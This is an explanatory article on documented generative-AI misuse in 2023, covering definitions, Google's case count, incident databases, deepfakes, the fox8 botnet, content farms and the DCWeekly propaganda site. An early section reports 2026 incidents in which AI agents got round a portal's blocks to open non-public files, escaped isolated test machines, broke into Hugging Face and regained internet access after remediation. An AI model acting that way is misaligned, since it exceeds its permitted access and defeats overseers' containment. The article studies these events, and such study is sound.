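# Documented misuse of generative AI in 2023: the cases, what they show about attackers, and how misuse is monitored

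## What counts as misuse, and what AI tools could a bad actor use in 2023?

A person or organisation misuses generative AI by deliberately using it to do harm or to help someone else do harm. Generative AI systems produce text, code, images, audio or video on request. Laboratories had built such systems for years, but the general public got access to good ones only between the summer of 2022 and the spring of 2023. Fraudsters, propagandists, state-backed hackers and people with a private grudge soon began using them. In the cases that journalists, police and companies documented during 2023, a person decided to do harm and used the software to do it.

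### Misuse, accident and loss of control

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google researchers based on about 200 media reports, defines misuse as a person's deliberate act that may lead to harm. A scam that fools nobody therefore still counts. The definition also includes attacks on the AI systems themselves, but most of the attacks in the study were demonstrations by researchers. The harm to the public came mainly from people using working systems rather than attacking them.

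The boundary of what counts as misuse is unclear. Marchal and colleagues found uses that broke no terms of service and showed no open malice, such as political outreach or self-promotion that blurred the line between authenticity and deception. Whether these count as misuse depends on how much harm one sees in them.

Accidents don't count as misuse. In 2023 a New York lawyer asked the chatbot ChatGPT for precedents and filed a brief citing court decisions that it had invented. He said he believed the cases were real. Chatbots make such false statements because they generate plausible text without checking it against the world, a fault researchers call hallucination. If the lawyer had asked for fake precedents to deceive the judge, the same text would have been misuse. The user's intention is often impossible to tell from the text alone, which makes it harder to detect misuse by reading what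 a model writes.

Loss of control is different from misuse. It occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Clear examples date from 2026 and involve AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set an internal model to gather information about public spending on medicines. An Australian government statistics portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests. Nobody had asked the agent to break in, but it found a way round the blocks and opened non-public files, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Anthony Albanese added there that investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information.

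A larger breach followed in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on computers it meant to keep isolated from the internet. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI's staff rebuilt a compromised internal service on 8 July, but the models regained internet access the same day, and the company did not begin to shut down the test runs until 19 July.

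Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a less clear case. Models built by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, also gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company traced this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. If the models were only carrying out an exercise on a network that should have been closed, the episode is closer to an accident than to misuse.

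Definitions differ on how severe an event must be to count as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some definitions require that people have no clear way to regain control, while the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply anything irreversible. They proposed a scale based on how severe the harm is and how difficult it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the utmost severity, such as human extinction. On the evidence so far, the breaches of 2026 look like deviations, though the one in the Hugging Face case continued after a first attempt to end it.

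The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, also treats misuse separately from malfunctions. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report counts both invented information and loss of control as malfunctions.

### Which danger comes first?

Misuse requires only a tool that follows instructions and a person willing to use it for harm. This is a much lower bar than loss of control, which requires a system that can pursue a goal over many steps, has access to something worth damaging, and can get past whatever people put in its way. Chatbots in early 2023 answered one request at a time, which was enough for someone who wanted a fraudulent letter.

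Making a model follow its user's wishes more faithfully reduces the chance that it will do something nobody wanted, but it doesn't prevent misuse, because the model is equally useful to a user who wants to do harm. The remedy for misuse is a model that sometimes refuses its user, or a company that monitors what users ask for.

In 2023 researchers and executives argued publicly over which danger of AI deserved attention first. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks laid much of the foundation for today's chatbots, left Google and gave several interviews in the first week of May, and both sides could quote him. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, reported that he told the *New York Times* it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from using the technology for bad ends. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech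 will get smarter*, reported that he was particularly worried about elections and war, and that he suggested a treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hamilton noted that the convention had not prevented probable chemical attacks in Syria.

However, Hinton described to the BBC a scenario in which a bad actor misuses AI and then loses control of it. A ruler such as Vladimir Putin gives robots the ability to set their own subgoals, and the robots end up with the subgoal of gaining power.

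By 5 May, Hinton had shifted his emphasis to the risk of superintelligent AI taking control from people. In the PBS interview published by Bennett and Cuevas, he listed fake news, polarisation and lost jobs, but said he wanted to talk about this risk instead. He argued that people give a system a goal and let it choose the intermediate steps, as a traveller who wants to reach the airport first finds a taxi. Because more power makes almost any goal easier to reach, a sufficiently capable system may seek power as a step towards a reasonable goal, even if nobody wanted it to. Hinton did not want this to distract from present harms, which he called very important. He raised it partly because a machine takeover would threaten every country, so rival governments might cooperate against it as they once did to avoid nuclear war.

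In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in March 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for paying attention to criminals. He doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, and in the near term he worried about what he called mediocre AI, which is unreliable but widely deployed. He argued that the damage a system can do depends less on its intelligence than on its access. Criminals now knew about language models, and companies were connecting those models to other software and to people. He cited a report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, predicted faster and more convincing fraud at greater scale. This was a forecast, since little measurable misuse had happened yet.

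Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put misuse first for a different reason when he spoke to a United States Senate panel in July 2023. He grouped the risks by when they would arise. Bias was already present, and threats to humanity as a whole were further off. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quotes him as saying that the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", because AI might make biological weapons easier to produce. He was thus worried about malicious people using tools more capable than any then on sale.

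Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, was most concerned about loss of control. More than 1,000 technologists had just signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky replied with an essay in *TIME*, and jacquesthibs (2023) posted extracts from it in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He argued that six months was too short because the field had needed more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and making superhuman AI safe, even in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could easily take half as long. He also held that researchers could not rely on trial and error, since a failure with a superhuman system would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

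These positions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky argued that a danger that arrives later may still need work sooner, if the work takes 30 years. Marcus was writing about what people could already do with software on sale, and he refused to treat the choice as either/or. Marcus was right about the order in which the dangers would arrive, since people misused AI throughout 2023 and the breaches at the Medicare portal and Hugging Face came three years later. That order doesn't show which danger is larger, and the 2023 cases can't refute Yudkowsky, because his claim was about systems that did not yet exist.

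### The tools of 2023

Seven products accounted for much of what an ordinary person could do with generative AI in 2023. Four generated text, two generated pictures and one generated voices.

| Tool | Public release | What it could do | Cost to the user | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | July 2022 | Images from a written description; convincing photographs of people by March 2023 | From $10 a month, after a limited free trial | Hosted |
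| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Images from a description; changes to existing pictures | Free, given a computer with a good graphics card | Downloadable |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Conversation, prose in many languages, computer code | Free; $20 a month for a faster service from February 2023 | Hosted |
| ElevenLabs voice cloning | January 2023 | Any text spoken in a voice copied from a short recording | From $5 a month once the company put cloning behind a paywall | Hosted |
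| LLaMA | February 2023, for approved researchers; leaked in early March | Continuing a text; no training to refuse requests | Free | Downloadable |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | More accurate text and code than the first ChatGPT, and better reasoning | $20 a month through ChatGPT, or a charge by volume | Hosted |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Text and code, with a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests | Free, for most commercial use as well | Downloadable |

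A person who already had a suitable computer could start using any of these for $20 a month or less. Generating text in bulk was also cheap. In March 2023 OpenAI began selling programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT for $0.002 per thousand tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and a thousand tokens make about 750 English words. At that price, a thousand emails of 150 words each cost roughly 40 cents to generate. With GPT-4, which cost six cents per thousand tokens of output, the same batch would have cost about $12.

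The last column of the table matters most for the study of misuse. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company. Every request and answer passes through those computers, so the operator can keep records, refuse requests, close accounts or pass evidence to the police. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model acquired in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, and the developer receives no record of the requests.

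Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the internet forum 4chan, and within days programmers had the smallest version running on a laptop. Meta could ask websites to take the files down, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. It released the weights of Llama 2 deliberately. Meta had trained the chat version to refuse harmful requests, but a user with some skill could undo this by training the model further.

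The image generator Stable Diffusion posed the same problem. Its developers supplied a filter against sexual images, but it ran on the user's computer and could be switched off there. Midjourney's users, by contrast, typed most of their requests into shared channels on the chat service Discord, where the company and often other customers could see them.

A company that hosts a model can see each request but not its purpose or consequences. OpenAI, for example, could see that someone had asked for a polite letter from a bank, but not who received it. A banned customer could also return under another name. Hosts also had to deal with jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model gives answers its developer trained it to refuse. Marchal and colleagues class jailbreaking as an attack on the system itself because it aims to bypass the model's safeguards.

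Even that partial view is missing for open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can copy and modify these models and run them outside controlled environments, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. Websites that distribute the files can remove them, but people who have already downloaded them keep their copies. Investigators usually learn of the misuse when a picture or message reaches a victim, or when police seize a computer, and the picture or message may carry no sign of which model made it. Documented cases therefore come disproportionately from hosted services, whose operators had logs to search, so a shortage of reported cases involving LLaMA or its successors is weak evidence that criminals didn't use them.

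## How do we know what happened, and what do the counts show?

No authority kept a general count of AI misuse in 2023, and the laws that now require some AI companies to report serious incidents came later. Public knowledge of that year's misuse comes mostly from journalists, and some comes from courts, police and the companies. Researchers have since gathered the news stories into datasets and counted them. These counts are a fair guide to the kinds of misuse that reached the press, but they are poor evidence of how much misuse there was.

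### Google's count of 191 cases

The most detailed count for the period comes from a study by Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's think tank Jigsaw and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. They collected reports published between January 2023 and early March 2024, so the figures include some cases from 2024. They used a proprietary tool to scan social media, blogs and news sites for signs of abuse, and searched by hand for articles that combined a term such as "deepfake" or "Midjourney" with one such as "harass" or "fake". After removing duplicates and items outside their definition of misuse, they had 191 cases.

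Two authors independently read each report to identify the tactics in it, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They also noted the main goal of each case when the reporting gave enough context, but called this an educated guess.

The table below lists the ten tactics that exploit an AI system's ordinary capabilities. One column counts every pairing of a tactic with a medium, so an invented persona with a generated face and generated posts counts twice. The last column counts each use of a tactic once, and its figures are sums of the study's breakdown by goal.

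| Tactic | What the person does | Pairs of tactic and medium | Uses of the tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Acts as a real person, for example by calling voters in a politician's voice | 56 | 55 |
| Sockpuppeting | Makes an invented person speak or act online | 48 | 31 |
| Scaling and amplification | Produces or spreads material in bulk | 44 | 34 |
| Falsification | Presents an invented event, place or document as real | 34 | 29 |
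| Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) | Makes sexual images of an adult without consent | 24 | 22 |
| Appropriated likeness | Uses or alters a real person's appearance in a fixed image | 20 | 20 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | Uses someone's work without permission | 12 | 11 |
| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Makes sexual images of children | 10 | 9 |
| Targeting and personalisation | Tailors material to a particular victim or audience | 7 | 5 |
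| Counterfeit | Imitates a brand or work and passes off the copy as genuine | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 258 | 219 |

Four of the tactics imitate adults: impersonation, sockpuppeting, NCII and appropriated likeness. The study's main finding is that together they make up 148 of the 258 pairs, or 57%. They also account for 58% of uses. Sockpuppets are invented people, so only the other three tactics, with 100 pairs (39% of the total), involved the likeness of an actual adult. Impersonation relied on audio (28 pairs) and video (21 pairs), whereas falsification drew mostly on images and text.

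Opinion manipulation was the most common goal, at 26.5%, followed by profit at 20.5%, fraud at 18.1%, harassment at 6.4% and cyberattacks at 1.2%. Marchal and colleagues describe these figures as shares of reported cases, but the table they are calculated from has 249 entries for 191 cases. Each entry is one use of a tactic, so a fraud that combined an invented persona with mass mailing counts twice. The 249 entries include 30 attacks on AI systems themselves, which are not in the table above.

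The counts also include 37 entries whose goal was research, mostly demonstrated attacks on AI systems, which don't belong in an estimate of what criminals or propagandists did. Excluding them leaves 212 entries and raises the shares to 31% for opinion manipulation, 24% for profit and 21% for fraud. Cyberattacks stay at about 1%, or three entries.

How much of this was malicious depends on the classification. Marchal and colleagues treat opinion manipulation and profit as goals that people can pursue without meaning harm. The goals they regard as adversarial by definition, such as fraud, harassment and terrorism, account for 74 of the 212 entries, about a third. But this division leaves some plainly abusive conduct out of the adversarial group. Half of the 22 uses of NCII fall under profit, because the makers sold the images or charged for making them. The 6.4% for harassment therefore does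 not cover all the sexual abuse. NCII and CSAM together account for 31 of the 249 entries, or 12%.

### What the news leaves out

Three entries for cyberattacks is very few, given that sellers on underground markets were already offering AI hacking services at the time. The count is low because the entries come from news reports. A faked picture of a politician has no effect unless people see it, and once they do, a journalist can write about it. A criminal who uses a chatbot to improve malicious code has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim sees only the damage. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that news outlets prefer sensational material, that covert uses such as disguising malicious code may be missing, and that companies may keep what they know to themselves.

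One of the study's better-known conclusions is that most misuse needed little technical skill. The reported cases in its dataset support this, but reporters were least likely to discover skilled and secret uses, so the conclusion may not hold for misuse as a whole. The same applies to attacks on AI systems. Marchal and colleagues found only two outside research, and warned that the real number might be higher.

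Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe how such gaps build up in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. An event has to pass six stages before it appears in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record the event and pass the record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definitions. Losses at these stages compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a faked video of a politician has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a fraudulent letter written by a chatbot has a 50% chance. About 53% of the videos would reach the database, but fewer than 2% of the letters. If there were equal numbers of each to begin with, the database would contain about 34 videos for every letter.

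Counts of media reports can understate even well-covered misuse. The technology news site 404 Media, some of whose articles are in the Google dataset, objected that such counts fail to capture the scale of sexual deepfakes. One of its stories was about a single person who had made 53,190 non-consensual images of celebrities and earned money from them on the membership site Patreon. A dataset of this kind counts that story as one case, the same as a story about one faked photograph. The journalist still thought the study was probably right about the general direction, which seems reasonable. The figures can support a claim that impersonation was more common in the news than counterfeiting, but not a claim that it was 18 times as common as AI-assisted hacking, though the entries would give roughly that ratio.

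### Three public databases

Three projects keep a running record of harm involving AI, including accidents and malfunctions as well as misuse. They are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Database | What it admits | Who finds and sorts the material | Size |
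|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | A specific event of alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a causal part | Contributors submit reports, and human editors review them | 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Public incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | The public submits reports, and editors review them | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 |
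| OECD monitor | Incidents that caused harm, and hazards that plausibly could | Language models sort news stories from a monitoring service | About 19,660 incidents and hazards in December 2026 |

The AIID has the strictest rules. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. Deliberate misuse qualifies even if the software worked as its maker intended. A deceptive video that stays in a laboratory is an "issue" rather than an incident, but it becomes an incident once someone circulates it to defraud investors. If a bank employee stops a victim of a voice-cloning scam from sending money, the event counts as near harm.

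To test the causal link, AIID editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A fraudulent email written by a chatbot should fail this test if the fraudster could have written it equally well. Because editors decide whether AI made a difference before they count a case as an incident, nobody can use the number of AIID incidents to prove that it did.

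AIAAIC has a broader scope. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". The repository also covers job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Both AIAAIC and the AIID draw mainly on general and trade news, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Human review filters out irrelevant stories but introduces the reviewers' own judgement. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) questions whether three of the incidents it examined met every definition of an AI incident, and recommends regular audits.

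The OECD monitor is much larger because it is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups news articles into events, and language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or irrelevant. The software adds new articles to an event for four days, after which an article about the same event is likely to become a separate entry. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024. It used an older method for the 2023 entries and is reclassifying them, so differences between 2023 and later years may partly reflect the change of method.

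A test by Mengesha and colleagues shows how far entries can outnumber events. They searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends. A single AIID entry, by contrast, can cover many people. The 12 AIID matches for the same year represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, mostly because two entries summarised wider patterns.

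*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three databases in September 2026. It screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and combined records of the same event, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone, whose website listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards that month. Using the website's total as a count of harmful events would therefore greatly overstate their number.

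Li and colleagues offer the best check on the Google study. They combined the AIID and AIAAIC, left out the OECD monitor because of its automatic sorting and broad definition, and classified 499 generative AI incidents by hand. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, or 40%, more than any other cause. The malicious cases were largely deepfakes used for impersonation, political falsehoods, pornography and scams. The next most common causes were developers' collection and use of data (86 incidents) and undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80).

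This fits what Marchal and colleagues found, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent. Both teams depended on the press and would miss whatever it missed. Li and colleagues suspect that deepfake impersonation is overreported because it is sensational and easy to understand. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they imagined the worst plausible outcome. Their figures are better evidence of what people used AI for than of how much damage it did.

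A growing count would not by itself show that misuse was becoming more effective. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw total mixes the willingness to report, the amount of AI in use, and the harm done per use. They could roughly separate these factors in their study of chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which users sought support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%.

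The same calculation doesn't work for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't announce their attempts and most failures go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they had to label both trends "unclassifiable". For voice-cloning fraud, they could compare losses only with a broad population, because nobody knew how many people criminals had targeted.

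Companies could supply some of the missing information but seldom disclose it publicly. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had disclosed only 33 of them, fewer than 2%, in those filings. The rule requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and fraud against someone unconnected to the company rarely matters to them. The comparison excludes private companies such as OpenAI.

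### How strong is the proof that AI was used?

Datasets can also wrongly include cases in which AI played no part. The AIID records allegations without determining whether they are true. People forged documents, mimicked voices and invented online personas long before 2023, so a confirmed deception may not have involved AI. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to look for a named system, an admission, a technical description or a credible attribution. They warn against guessing the developer from the material's style or a product's popularity.

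The strongest evidence is the provider's log, which exists only for hosted models. It is recorded at the moment of use, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Its main weakness is that outsiders usually have to trust the company's summary. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes the general point that developers can gather comprehensive data about incidents on their own systems, but nobody else can analyse reports they keep internal. A log also can't establish who was using the model.

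A confession or a court finding comes next. The person who made a fake knows how it was made, and a court can test that account against seized devices, payments and messages. But the wording of a finding matters, because a court may convict someone of fraud without deciding which software produced the voice or picture. Atherton and McGregor let editors state a formal finding as fact, but they treat the wrongdoing as an allegation if the case was settled without an admission.

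Forensic analysis is less certain because the expert works backwards from the finished product. Some traces are hard to explain without AI, such as a chatbot's stock refusal left in a published article. More often the evidence is a score from a detection program, which expresses a likelihood and can be wrong. Atherton and McGregor caution that a detector's output alone may not justify stating as fact that AI made something. Marchal and colleagues expect that as detectors improve, people will find new ways to evade them. Analysts also need the file, and many fraudulent phone calls are never recorded.

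The weakest evidence that AI was used is the victim's belief that it was. Someone who reports hearing a relative plead for money may have heard a voice clone, or a human impostor who seemed convincing because the line was bad and the listener was afraid. Publicity about voice cloning makes people quicker to suspect AI. Marchal and colleagues also describe prominent people who dismissed damaging evidence as AI-generated, leaving others to prove that it was real. A victim's account can be good evidence of the call and the money lost, but it can't establish on its own what produced the voice.

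## How was AI used to mislead the public and fill the web with false content?

Influencing opinion was the most common goal in the news reports that Marchal and colleagues counted, but a report that someone tried to mislead the public doesn't establish that anyone was misled. AI clearly increased the amount of false or junk material published in 2023. Some of it reached a few hundred viewers, while members of the US Congress repeated one story. Hardly anyone measured whether the material changed what people believed or did.

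### Fake pictures, voices and newsreaders

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a fake picture of black smoke rising beside a building near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several accounts with blue ticks, which anyone could buy by then, shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The Russian state broadcaster RT shared it too, and an Indian television channel reported the explosion as real. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by at most about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The local fire department announced that there had been no explosion.

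Nobody identified who made the picture or what software they used. Analysts judged it to be AI-generated because of faults such as a fence that blended into the crowd barriers in front of it. The timing suggests that the picture probably caused the dip, though dips this small are common on any trading day. AI's contribution is less clear, because an old photograph of a different fire, posted by the same false Bloomberg account, might have had the same effect.

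The best-known political case is a recording that appeared on social media two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it, two people seemed to plan electoral fraud, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. The voices resembled those of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist. Both said the conversation was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI in the audio, but its maker remained unknown. The recording was harder to answer because Slovak law imposes a campaign silence in the last 48 hours before a vote.

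Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, won about 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, and some foreign commentators later called the election the first that a deepfake had swung. The gap between the exit polls and the result is poor evidence for that claim and looks like ordinary polling error. People answer exit polls after voting, and the recording had been circulating for two days by then, so any votes it changed would already have affected their answers.

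In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a 2024 rebuttal in the Harvard Kennedy School's journal on misinformation, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued that the usual account leaves out what had made Slovak voters receptive to such a story, including pro-Russian disinformation and low trust in institutions. They also pointed to politicians' role in spreading fakes. A margin of five percentage points is a lot to attribute to one clip, but the recording's effect is unknown because nobody compared the intentions of voters who had heard it with those of similar voters who hadn't.

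Synthetic newsreaders were easier to trace. In February 2023 Graphika, a company that analyses social media, reported that accounts in a pro-China network called Spamouflage had promoted videos from an invented broadcaster, Wolf News. Graphika found the same presenters in unrelated marketing videos and traced them to Synthesia, a London company whose software makes an on-screen actor read any text a customer types. This match is stronger evidence of AI generation than a fault in an image, because a known product offers the identical face. The scripts were in clumsy English, and the videos drew a few hundred views at most.

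In the same month, presenters from Synthesia's catalogue appeared on a YouTube channel called House of News and claimed in English that reports of Venezuela's economic collapse were exaggerated. These videos drew hundreds of thousands of views. Someone had paid YouTube to show them as advertisements, and Venezuelan state television also broadcast them. Since the Chinese and Venezuelan videos used the same software, the difference in their audiences must have come mostly from distribution. Views of an advertisement are a weak measure of attention, and no one tested whether viewers thought better of the economy afterwards.

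Spamouflage tried again after wildfires killed about 100 people on the Hawaiian island of Maui in August 2023. Its accounts claimed that the American military had started the fires while testing a "weather weapon", illustrating this with pictures of burning coastal roads and houses. Microsoft's threat analysts, who attributed the campaign to China, judged that AI had generated some of the pictures. They found the claim in at least 31 languages, but little evidence that such efforts swayed opinion. Americans were spreading similar theories on their own, so a rise in belief would have been difficult to trace to these posts.

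These cases all involve deception, so they may give a lopsided picture of how propagandists use AI. *Generative Propaganda* draws on interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, as well as Indian influencers, political consultants and advertisers. It concludes that deception was neither the main motive for using AI nor the main way AI had an effect. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. A cartoonish video can persuade people who know it is synthetic, but a list of exposed fakes would leave it out.

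### The fox8 botnet

Text gives investigators fewer clues than pictures do. They found much of the machine-written material of 2023 only because its publishers were careless. ChatGPT's refusals often included the phrase "as an AI language model", and programs that automatically posted its answers posted the refusals too.

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to late April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. Most of these were innocent. In a sample of 100 accounts, 76 probably belonged to people quoting the chatbot. While checking the sample, the researchers noticed that some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites. They collected all 1,140 accounts that did so and named the group "fox8" after one of the sites.

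The fox8 accounts used selfies taken from other people's pages and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The three websites, registered on 8 and 9 February 2023 with the owner's identity hidden, looked like news outlets but took their articles from publications such as *Vox* and *Forbes*. Pop-up messages on the sites urged visitors to install suspicious software. On average, about a quarter of an account's posts were original tweets, and the rest were replies, retweets and quotations. Pairs of fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as pairs in a comparison group of people who had also tweeted the telltale phrase.

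The accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed the use of a chatbot. In 81% of these, the chatbot refused to write something harmful or hateful, and in another 12% it said it couldn't do what the operator wanted, such as browse Twitter. Yang and Menczer warn against concluding that most of the botnet's output was hateful, since hateful requests are the most likely to produce a refusal. They infer the use of ChatGPT from tweets that mention OpenAI, and cannot determine how much of the remaining text came from it. Existing detection software could not reliably distinguish the accounts from those run by humans.

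The average fox8 account had 74 followers, about 14 of which were other fox8 accounts. That suggests a small audience, though the accounts also replied to strangers, who might have seen the replies. Yang and Menczer didn't measure how many people read the tweets, visited the websites or lost money. They suspected that fox8 was "the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible because an operator could easily have filtered out posts containing the phrase they searched for, and a model without safeguards wouldn't have produced refusals in the first place.

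### Content farms

Other publishers used chatbots to fill whole websites and earn money from advertising. These content farms existed long before ChatGPT, but their owners had to pay writers, however little, or copy other people's articles. A chatbot could produce hundreds of new articles a day for a few dollars. Automated auctions usually place the ads on these sites, and advertisers may not know where their ads will appear.

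NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, began counting AI content farms in the spring of 2023. It counts a site if there is clear evidence that AI produces much of the content without significant human oversight, and if the site hides this from readers, who could easily assume that people wrote it. The count rose from 49 at the start of May 2023 to more than 600 by that December. It reached 1,271 in May 2025 and passed 2,000 that October.

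Part of the growth in the number of known sites may be due to better searching. All 49 sites on the first list had published at least one chatbot error message, so the list included only sites careless enough to leave one in. A count of websites also doesn't measure how many people read them, and much of what the sites publish is dull rewriting of true stories. In June 2023 NewsGuard found one site publishing about 1,200 articles a day. It also found advertisements from 141 well-known brands on AI content farms, and Google's advertising service had placed more than 90% of those advertisements. This is good evidence of a business model based on advertising, but it doesn't show that the public believed anything false.

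Occasionally an invented story spread beyond the site that published it. In November 2023 a site called Global Village Space reported that the psychiatrist of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had killed himself. NewsGuard found that the story appeared to be an AI rewrite of a satirical article from 2010. Iranian state television picked it up, and social media users repeated it in several languages. The site was set up to collect advertising money, but its story became material for political propaganda, perhaps without its owner intending it.

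### DCWeekly before and after it adopted a language model

The best evidence of how AI changed a propagandist's work comes from DCWeekly, a website with fictitious journalists that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it was part of a Russian influence operation. The researchers had already downloaded almost everything the site had published, including articles from before and after it began using AI.

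*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, its operators copied stories word for word, largely from RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, changing at most the original outlet's name. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere. One article carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked notes mentioned instructions to take a cynical tone about NATO or to favour Republicans. The operators also had the model score incoming stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

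The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues left the two months before the change out of this comparison because production had slowed by then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

DCWeekly averaged about 660 articles a week over the eight months. By comparison, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. But the two figures measure different kinds of work, because DCWeekly could already produce articles easily by copying before September, and many of the Agency's items were posts for invented people to publish.

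AI seems to have mattered more for the choice of sources. A site that only copies must find articles that already have the slant it wants. Once a model could rewrite and translate articles, DCWeekly drew on Fox News and a range of Russian state media. To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that describes each article as a mixture of 28 topics. They calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article on topic i. Using the natural logarithm, an article about a single topic scores zero, and one divided equally between two topics scores 0.69.

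The average mixture of topics within an article rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though Wack and colleagues call it almost double. This measure can miss variety across the site, because the average would be zero if each article covered a single, different topic. A separate analysis gives clearer evidence that the subjects changed. It used a program to score how strongly articles from June and October matched a description. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The war between Israel and Hamas began in October, but the increases remained after the researchers adjusted for discussion of Israel and Ukraine. It is unclear whether the operators wanted more crime stories or got them along with the new sources.

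The researchers then tested whether the new articles were less convincing. An earlier experiment, described in a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), had compared articles by GPT-3 with human-written propaganda and found that AI could write persuasive propaganda. Wack and colleagues used much the same method with articles from a real campaign. They randomly chose ten DCWeekly articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. The 880 American adults in the final sample said how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

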